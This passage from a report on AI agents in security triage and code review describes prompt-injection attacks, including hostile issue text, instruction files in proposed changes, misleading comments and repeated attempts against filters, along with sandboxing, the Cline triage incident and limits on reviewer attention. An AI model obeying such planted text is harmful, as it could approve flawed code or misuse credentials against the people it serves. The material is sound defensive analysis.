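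The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong user or the wrong hour.

The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and reaches a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. It closed 3.1% of the attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts and cost about $0.11 per alert.

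That result is less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, while AIDA missed seven. Choosing those rules would have required knowing which alerts were attacks, and in another network the same errors might be harmless. But the 220 alerts came almost entirely from attackers scanning for weaknesses, and AIDA missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. In a second simulated attack, with more varied methods, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

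A team may not need all three agents. On a sample of 300 alerts, AIDA's investigator alone found the same share of attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens, but it raised more false alarms. It still recorded an empty search as an open question when the result didn't establish a harmless explanation. A team can add that rule to any playbook, for agents or people.

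## Protecting the system from instructions in the material it reads

Review and triage systems read text that other people wrote. A review agent reads the author's code, comments and description of the change. A triage system reads vulnerability reports, suspicious emails and logs, which record what outsiders send to the server. A language model may treat part of this text as an instruction, a problem that security engineers call prompt injection.

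Developers can fix an SQL injection vulnerability by keeping data separate from commands. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompts have no equivalent fix. A model receives the guidelines, the code and the description as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark the data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but he doubts that this will ever remove the risk. He also notes that the security foundation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications.

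He therefore recommends limiting what the system can do when the model follows the wrong text. The main defences, strongest first, are:

| Defence | What happens if the model follows hostile text |
|---|---|
| No unnecessary tools or secrets | The model can't use what it doesn't have |
| A few permitted answers | The model can only give a wrong answer from the list |
| Ordinary code carries out the action | The code still applies its own rules |
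| Guidelines from the approved branch | The author can't rewrite the rules, but can still mislead the model elsewhere |
| A person approves runs for unknown contributors | The run never starts if the person spots the problem |
| Cleaning of inputs and outputs | Output cleaning can remove some of the harm |
| Tests at every release | The team may find the weakness before an attacker does |

### Tools and secrets

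David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who opens an issue on GitHub can't run commands on the company's build machines, so the agent that reads the issue shouldn't be able to either.

This is hard to do in CI, where programs in the same run usually share a machine and its credentials. *Under the hood* (2026) describes how GitHub separates these programs in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in CI. The agent runs in its own container, with read-only access to GitHub and a firewall that limits which internet addresses it can reach. Even the credential for calling the language model stays in a separate proxy. Coding agents also need the compilers and scripts on the machine, so GitHub lets them read the machine's files but hides selected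 directories.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave a triage system too much access. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the company added an AI workflow to sort issues on GitHub. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run shell commands. In February 2026, an unauthorised party used a compromised credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, people who installed the tool also got a second program they hadn't asked for. That program was harmless, but someone with the same credential could have published a malicious one.

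The triage workflow had only read access to the code, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published releases. A researcher reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until the researcher made it public 39 days later. Cline then removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential, so the exposed one kept working for another eight days.

Cline has since removed AI triage, and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell access. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and the company has stopped using long-lived credentials to publish to npm, the registry that distributes the tool. Other teams should check what their agents share with more privileged jobs, because a list of the agents' permissions won't show what is shared.

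### Vercel's two permitted answers

Vercel's risk classifier has no tools and can rate a change only as high or low risk. Ordinary code then approves a low-risk change or posts a warning on a high-risk one. If the classifier returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a human reviewer, which Vercel calls "fail-open".

The model can't override Vercel's fixed rules on very large changes and files with designated owners. Changes from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, get a risk label but never automatic approval.

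An attacker would want the classifier to label a risky change as low risk. A change with a serious flaw could then merge without review if it was in a file with no designated owner and came from a trusted account. The attacker could also try again with another change. Vercel understates this danger when it says the worst result of a successful attack is that one low-risk change gets approved. The damage is still much smaller than if the model could run commands, but it depends on how completely the team has listed its sensitive files.

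A review agent has to write comments, so its output can't be restricted to two possible answers. GitHub instead lets the agent propose actions but not carry them out. After the agent exits, ordinary code checks that each action is of a permitted type, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decides, hostile text can lead it to conclude that approval isn't necessary.

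### Guidelines from the approved branch

An agent that takes its guidelines from the proposed change lets the author edit the rules and the code together. Copilot code review now works this way, but until July 2026 it read its instructions from the branch that the change would merge into, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026). The earlier method was safer. The new one is convenient when Copilot only comments on colleagues' work, but risky when its approval counts.

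Organisation-wide instructions offer some protection, since only an organisation's owners can set them and a proposed change can't edit them. However, GitHub gives Copilot both the organisation's and the repository's instructions, and ranks the repository's higher. An instruction file in the proposed change could therefore override a company security rule.

GitHub made the opposite choice for a type of CI workflow that can use secrets while handling outsiders' changes. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that these workflows now always come from the repository's default branch. Previously they could come from any branch a change targeted, and some old branches still had vulnerable workflows that the team had already fixed on the default branch. Guidelines on old branches can be out of date too. If the shop wrote its rule on customer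 records this year, last year's release branch won't have it, so the agent should load its guidelines from the default branch even when it reviews a change to an older branch.

A team can still test new guidelines before merging them. It can run the agent twice, once with the approved guidelines and once with the proposed ones, and let only the first run affect the merge.

Some text is meant to influence the result, such as a "break glass" comment at Cloudflare or a developer's "won't fix". Ordinary code should check that the person who wrote it is allowed to influence the result, because a model can't establish that from the text.

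### Changes from unknown contributors

Outsiders usually propose changes to open-source projects from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* says an ordinary CI run on such a change gets a read-only credential and no other secrets. In 2021, GitHub also began requiring someone with write access to approve runs for first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021).

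A project can apply this requirement to all outside contributors, which is safer because someone may stop counting as a first-time contributor after one merged typo fix. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* recommends the stricter setting for its review tool, which the company says is not hardened against prompt injection and is meant only for trusted changes. Agentic Workflows are stricter still. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says those triggered by pull requests don't run on forks unless the team allows it.

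The person who approves a run should first look for edits to build scripts, workflows and instruction files. Approval only allows the automation to start, and the change still needs a proper review before it merges. Vercel runs its classifier on changes from unknown authors without this check, which is reasonable because the classifier has no tools and can't approve those changes.

In June 2026, GitHub also closed a common gap by making its standard action for fetching code refuse, by default, to fetch a fork's code into the privileged type of workflow. GitHub (2026) warns that a workflow can still fetch that code in other ways.

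Checking who wrote a change can't catch hostile text that arrives through a trusted colleague. An employee might copy in a library from outside the company, or paste part of a public issue into the description of a change. Attackers can also steal employees' accounts. The limits on tools, answers and actions should therefore apply to everyone's changes.

### Cleaning inputs and outputs

Cloudflare's program assembles the coordinator's prompt from sections separated by markers. It deletes nine of these markers from any text that users wrote, so a merge request description can't appear to end early and start a new section. When engineers add a section with a new marker, they also need to add that marker to the list of markers to delete. Deleting markers protects the prompt's structure, but an instruction in ordinary words still reaches the model.

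Vercel removes certain invisible characters from everything its classifier reads, because the model could otherwise receive text that a person looking at the diff wouldn't see. It decided against escaping markup symbols as well, because that would garble legitimate code. Cleaning is limited when the agent has to examine the exact text of a change.

The system's outputs also need cleaning. Vercel's classifier has only two risk levels, but it also writes an explanation, which the system posts on GitHub. Vercel removes images and non-HTTPS links from this text. A more cautious team could remove all links.

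### Testing at every release

Vercel tests its classifier on three hostile examples every time it deploys, and the classifier has to classify all three correctly. The test can reveal that a new prompt or model has weakened a defence, but three examples can't show how the classifier would handle an attack nobody has thought of.

Testers should also run each example many times, because the model's answers vary. If a hostile text succeeds one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 30 runs have a 4% chance (0.9³⁰).

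The surrounding code is easier to test. A team can simulate an attacker with complete control of the model by replacing the model with a few lines of code that always answer "low risk". The team then submits test changes that the system should never approve automatically, such as one from a new contributor, one to a protected file and one that edits the guidelines. Because the code is deterministic, one run of each case is enough. The team can also submit a seriously flawed change from an ordinary employee. If the system approves it, the team knows that only the model's judgement was protecting that part of the codebase.

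Monitoring can catch some attacks that the tests miss. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Attackers will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

### Why a filter can't be the only barrier

Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile texts. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for honest mistakes, but a hostile contributor can revise the text and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The review agent may make this easier by posting a new verdict after each attempt. Vercel cites research in which attacks got past 12 published defences at least 71% of the time.

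Filters that block known hostile phrases are especially weak because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prompt injection filters but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks.

Hostile text doesn't have to contain an instruction. A comment above the shop's database query might falsely claim that another service has already checked who owns the orders. Honest developers often write comments like this, so a filter can't block them. The agent has to find the check in the code, and Liu and Gao's experiments suggest that models accept such assurances too readily. Triage systems face the same problem with emails and vulnerability reports, so a decision to close a case should rest on evidence that the sender couldn't have written, such as confirmation from the IT department.

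The agencies advise organisations not to rely on a single security mechanism, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting an agent decide alone whether a stranger's code may enter a product goes against this advice. The shop should therefore require an employee to approve every change from an outside contributor, whatever the agent's verdict. It can still let the agent block such changes, because a hostile author has little to gain from getting their own change blocked.

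## What human reviewers still do and how well their attention holds

Requiring a person to approve changes protects a company only if that person notices what the agent missed. Whether they notice depends on what agents tend to miss and how carefully people read code that an agent has already checked.

### What review agents miss

Cloudflare lists three kinds of problem that its agents regularly handle poorly. The agents lack the reasons behind a system's design, so they can't judge whether a change takes it in the right direction. They can't trace how a changed interface affects other systems. They can spot a missing lock, but not every sequence of events that leaves two parts of a program waiting for each other. The list is based on experience with tens of thousands of merge requests, but the company gives no counts.

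The benchmark by Yang and colleagues helps explain such failures. Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. So in about nine out of ten failures, the agent had opened the right file but hadn't worked out what was wrong.

Some of these bugs required knowledge from outside the repository, such as how a library or network protocol behaves. With others, the agent accepted what the author had written. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the author explained in both a comment and the description what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model endorsed it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard of correctness and mainly checked other parts of the file.

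Unwritten limits are even harder for the agent to catch. Suppose the invented shop's contract with its delivery company allows 100 requests a minute. A developer adds the delivery status of every past order to the download page, and the code passes all its tests. On the first busy evening, the page exceeds the limit and the delivery company blocks the shop's requests. The colleague who negotiated the contract would have seen the problem, but the agent could not have learned of the limit from the repository. The shop can add the limit to its guidelines only after somebody thinks of it.

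People and agents also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with 447 human comments on code quality and found that ChatGPT made only 10% of the points people had made. About 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, people did relatively better on maintainability and agents on severe bugs and reliability.

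The same researchers report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human figure follows from how they built the benchmark, with half the bugs caught by reviewers before the merge and half found by people later. The combined figure counts all of the first half as caught, plus the 64.2% of the second half that the agent caught ((100 + 64.2) ÷ 2 = 82.1). This is good evidence that agents catch bugs that people miss, but it doesn't show what people would still catch if they read the agent's comments first.

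### Changes to send to a person

The shop can turn these weaknesses into a list of changes that need a human reviewer, with a question for each:

| The change... | Question for the reviewer | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a component, or a second way of doing something | Does this fit where the system is going? | The owner of that part of the code |
| Alters an interface or data format that other systems use | Which systems rely on the old behaviour? | The owners of those systems |
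| Touches locks, queues, retries or shared data | What happens if two of these run at once, or one stops halfway? | An engineer who knows how the system runs under load |
| Depends on a supplier, a contract or a capacity limit | What is the limit, and what happens when we reach it? | Whoever runs the service or manages the contract |
| Controls access to money or customer data | Which check should be here, and where is it? | The security team or the code's owner |
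| Mixes several kinds of edit in a large diff | Can the author split it? | The author, before anyone reviews it |

A reviewer who hasn't read the code will find it harder to answer a specific question about it than to approve it. An agent can help route a change to the right reviewers even when it can't settle the question itself. For example, it can detect that an interface has changed and ask for a review from the owners of the systems that use it.

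Bug fixes also deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Yang and colleagues found that, after allowing for size and other features, agents' odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the change fixed another bug. They suspect that agents focus on whether the fix works and check less for what else it breaks. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, so it is useful to ask what else the fix affects.

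### When reviewers see the machine's comments first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how machine comments affect reviewers. They planted 48 faults and quality problems in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developer started without a review to work from. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In the rest, the developer started from a review that identified every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatic.

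| | No machine review | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Taken from the machine's review | 0 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Added by the reviewer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from them found few of the others. These developers reported more problems in total than those working alone, but the increase came from less serious ones. They also tended to comment on the lines that ChatGPT had pointed to, while developers working alone covered more of the code. ChatGPT missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

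Neither kind of machine review saved time. The developers had to interpret each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct.

The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so its results are compatible with ChatGPT's review doing anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. Agents have also improved greatly since GPT-4, and a better machine review should raise the total number of problems found. But if reviewers still look mainly at what the agent flags, a better agent doesn't make them more likely to find what it missed. The perfect reviews couldn't test this because they left no planted problem to find.

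Security triage provides similar evidence. In Microsoft's phishing trial, when the agent wrongly marked malicious emails as safe, analysts who saw its verdict missed far more of them than analysts who did not. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it. A code review agent that posts no findings could have a similar effect, though reading code is a different task from judging an email.

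Developers may still prefer the arrangement that carries this risk. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of a review tool. One presented its review at the start, and the other waited for the reviewer's questions. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which version helped them find more problems.

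It is also unclear whether people review less after an organisation introduces an automated reviewer. Human comments fell at Atlassian, but *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no significant fall in human comments per change at a company that introduced one. Comment counts also don't measure how carefully people read the code.

### An extra reviewer for Meta's riskiest changes

Paraspatki and colleagues tested whether more human attention improves review at Meta. Their five-week randomised experiment covered 15,794 changes that the company's Diff Risk Score ranked among the riskiest 5%. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the change without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

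| Outcome | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9.0% |
| All comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +1.0% |
| Time from publishing to closing | +0.5% |

These are all relative differences, and Meta doesn't publish the underlying rates. Assignment was random, so it is reasonable to attribute the differences to the new process. But the process combined an extra reviewer with a warning, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

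Reading time rose surprisingly little, given that the process added a reviewer. If the figure covers everyone who read the change, the extra reviewer's reading mostly replaced reading that others would have done. The fall in risk scores is also ambiguous, because authors could clear the warning by reworking a change until its score dropped below the threshold. Some probably made the change safer, but others may only have lowered its score.

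The researchers measured these proxies rather than production incidents, which would have been hard to compare in an experiment of this size. If 1% of such changes caused an incident, each half of the experiment would have had about 79 incidents, and the researchers could reliably have detected only a fall of about 40% or more.

Engineers complained that Meta's original reviewer recommender often picked the wrong person. Meta had trained it to predict who would respond to a change, so it favoured people who were often assigned reviews. A new recommender gave more weight to experience with the files and with the author's earlier work. In a second experiment, on 5,372 changes, the reviewers it recommended made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes. Reviewers also spent 10.8% more time reading. However, the total number of comments, the number of versions of each change and the final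 risk scores did not change significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra attention improved the code.

### Approvals without comments

Vercel found that people had approved over half of the changes in its largest repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Its conclusion that mandatory review "was already theater" goes too far, because a reviewer can read a correct change carefully and have nothing to say, and five minutes may be enough for a two-line edit.

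After Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from nearly 25 hours to nine. But the share of high-risk changes that people approved with little apparent scrutiny hardly moved, from 12.4% to 11.9%. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, although the classifier now attached a warning to each high-risk change, and some reviewers may have been repeating it. The figures suggest that smaller queues make review faster but don't necessarily make every reviewer more careful.

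Scrutiny may also decline as reviewers get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments they left on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

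Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, meaning that people inspect less because earlier changes turned out well. They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents may have improved. Their main argument against improvement as the explanation is that comments fell as approvals rose, but better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and comment less. Developers may also have learned to give the agents more suitable tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers' opinions, lists automation bias and fatigue among the questions that controlled and field studies should address. Planting faults in the changes would distinguish habituation from the other explanations, because a habituated reviewer would miss more of them.

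### Who reads code written by AI

Many agent-written changes on GitHub have no recorded human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. They then compared agent-written and human-written changes within the repositories that had both:

| Changes | Number | No recorded review | Only agents reviewed | At least one person reviewed |
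|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, repositories with both | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Human-written, repositories with both | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The second and third rows suggest that the difference in the first row comes mostly from differences between repositories. In repositories with both kinds of change, people took part in review at almost the same rate for each. The study also counts a change without comments as unreviewed, so it misses people who read the code and approved it without commenting.

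Human review of agent-written and human-written changes differed more in form than in frequency. Commands to an agent, such as a request to fix failing tests, made up 26% of human comments on agent-written changes and 1.6% on human-written ones. A company that counts human comments as evidence of oversight should exclude these commands, because instructing an agent is not the same as checking its work.

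Labelling code as AI-written doesn't seem to change reviewers' judgement much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking while people reviewed Python files with planted faults. Some sections were labelled as generated by a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), researchers randomly told reviewers that an author was junior or senior and had or hadn't used AI. Only the seniority label biased the ratings. Hiding the author's job title might help a company's reviews more than adding an AI label.

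### Whether a different model should check the code

If the same model writes and reviews the code, one misunderstanding could affect both steps. Evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model for the review reduces this risk.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and Codex solve programming problems and then review their own or each other's drafts. Self-review had opposite effects on the two models, probably because Claude had already checked its work thoroughly while writing, which left a second pass little to find, while Codex had more room to improve. A second pass could also break a correct program, as when a reviewer tidied a delicate boundary case.

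Any test of a second model needs to compare it with a second run of the first model, because a repeat run also produces new findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their combined findings.

Yang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, using GPT-5.6 Sol to combine three independent reviews. The percentages are for bugs among the first five findings:

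| Reviews combined | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people found later |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three by the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% |

Three reviews worked better than one, but using different models for them brought no further benefit. However, the benchmark contains changes from 2015 onwards and wasn't designed to test how models review their own code, so it can't rule out that a model misses the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. Using a different model for review is sensible if it costs no more, but it doesn't replace a human reviewer, because no model has information about the shop's delivery contract unless somebody provides it.

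### Three positions on human review

The first position is that a person should approve every change, so that someone who knows the system has a chance to notice what the agent can't and a named colleague shares responsibility. GitHub takes this position in a blog post, *Why Developers Will Always Own the Merge Button*, which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites. Paraspatki and colleagues add that peer review motivates authors to keep their standards high, an effect that could hold even when the reviewer has no comments.

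Vercel objects that if most approvals come without comments, a rule requiring human approval uses reviewers' limited attention on changes that don't need it. Supporters of the rule can reply that a company should fix a weak check before abolishing it, and that some standards require human review anyway. This reply is strongest when a person wrote the code. An agent has no reputation to protect, so only the developer who submits its work has that reason to write carefully.

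The second position is that people should review according to risk, as Vercel and Meta now do. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think the evidence supports removing human reviewers only from narrow changes with minor consequences, and want an accountable person to make the final decision on the rest. The best argument for this position is that reviewing style edits takes time away from reviewing changes to payments or permissions.

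A system that sorts changes by risk can make the same mistakes as one that reviews them. It may rate a change as low risk when the risk comes from an unwritten limit or a missing check. Fixed rules for sensitive paths and a random sample of unreviewed changes reduce this danger but don't remove it. Sorting also achieves little if the reviewer approves a faulty change that was flagged, as happened with the redirect at Vercel.

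The third position is that people should write the specification, check the tests and leave the code to machines. Yang and colleagues describe the full version as a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews code with little or no supervision. The software company StrongDM has a public site about its own factory, and Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can take over every purpose of review. The case for this position is that a specification is much shorter than the code that implements it, and that tests check every new version, while a reviewer reads a change only once.

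Tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. If a shop's specification says that customers can download their past orders, a test may check that Anna can download her own orders but not whether she can also download Ben's. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misreading of the specification can affect both. People can reduce these risks by writing tests for misuse as well as normal use, and by hiding some of the tests from the coding agent. Those tests would catch the flaw that lets Anna download Ben's orders, but code with a timing fault may still pass a test thousands of times before the fault appears.

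The second position best fits the current evidence for companies that can measure how well their sorting works. Until a company has measured this, it should have a person review every change. Leaving the code unread is reasonable for prototypes and internal tools whose failure would do little harm.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Most of the following measures are inexpensive, but the research gives more reason to try them than proof that they work.

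Reviewers have more time to read each change when their queues are shorter. A reviewer with five hours a week can spend about 23 minutes on each of 13 changes, or an hour on each of five. Shorter queues did little to reduce hasty approvals at Vercel, so a team should check the quality of reviews as well as shortening queues.

A reviewer can also judge the code before seeing the machine's comments. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own, though they didn't test this. The shop could let the author respond to the agent first, then hide the agent's threads from the human reviewer until she has recorded her findings. She will sometimes repeat the agent's points, so it makes sense to reserve this approach for high-risk changes.

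A team can measure reviewers' attention directly by seeding known faults in practice changes that the platform can't merge, then counting how many the reviewers report. Some of the practice changes should carry a false all-clear from the agent, to show how far people rely on it. If reviewers find 12 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for their recall runs from 39% to 78%, which is too wide to rank individuals but narrow enough to reveal a serious problem in the team. Managers should tell everyone about the programme in advance and use the results to improve the process, or reviewers will treat every change as a trap.

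Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many changes from the same agent. Complete rotation would lose the familiarity with files and authors that Meta's recommender selects for, so the organisation should rotate among people who already know that part of the code. Yu and colleagues also suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one reviewer. But if reviewers correctly approve 95% of changes, any 20 consecutive reviews have a 36% chance of all being approvals (0.95²⁰). Having a colleague reread a random sample of approved changes would reveal more than checking these runs.

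Reviewers' workloads have to include time for reading, or people will fit reviews into the gaps between other tasks. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how long they spend reading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, probably because changes spent longer in a queue. Meta records how long reviewers actively look at a change, and a team with similar data could compare that time with the size of the diff. A 400-line change to the permission system that somebody approved after viewing it for 90 seconds needs another reader before it merges.
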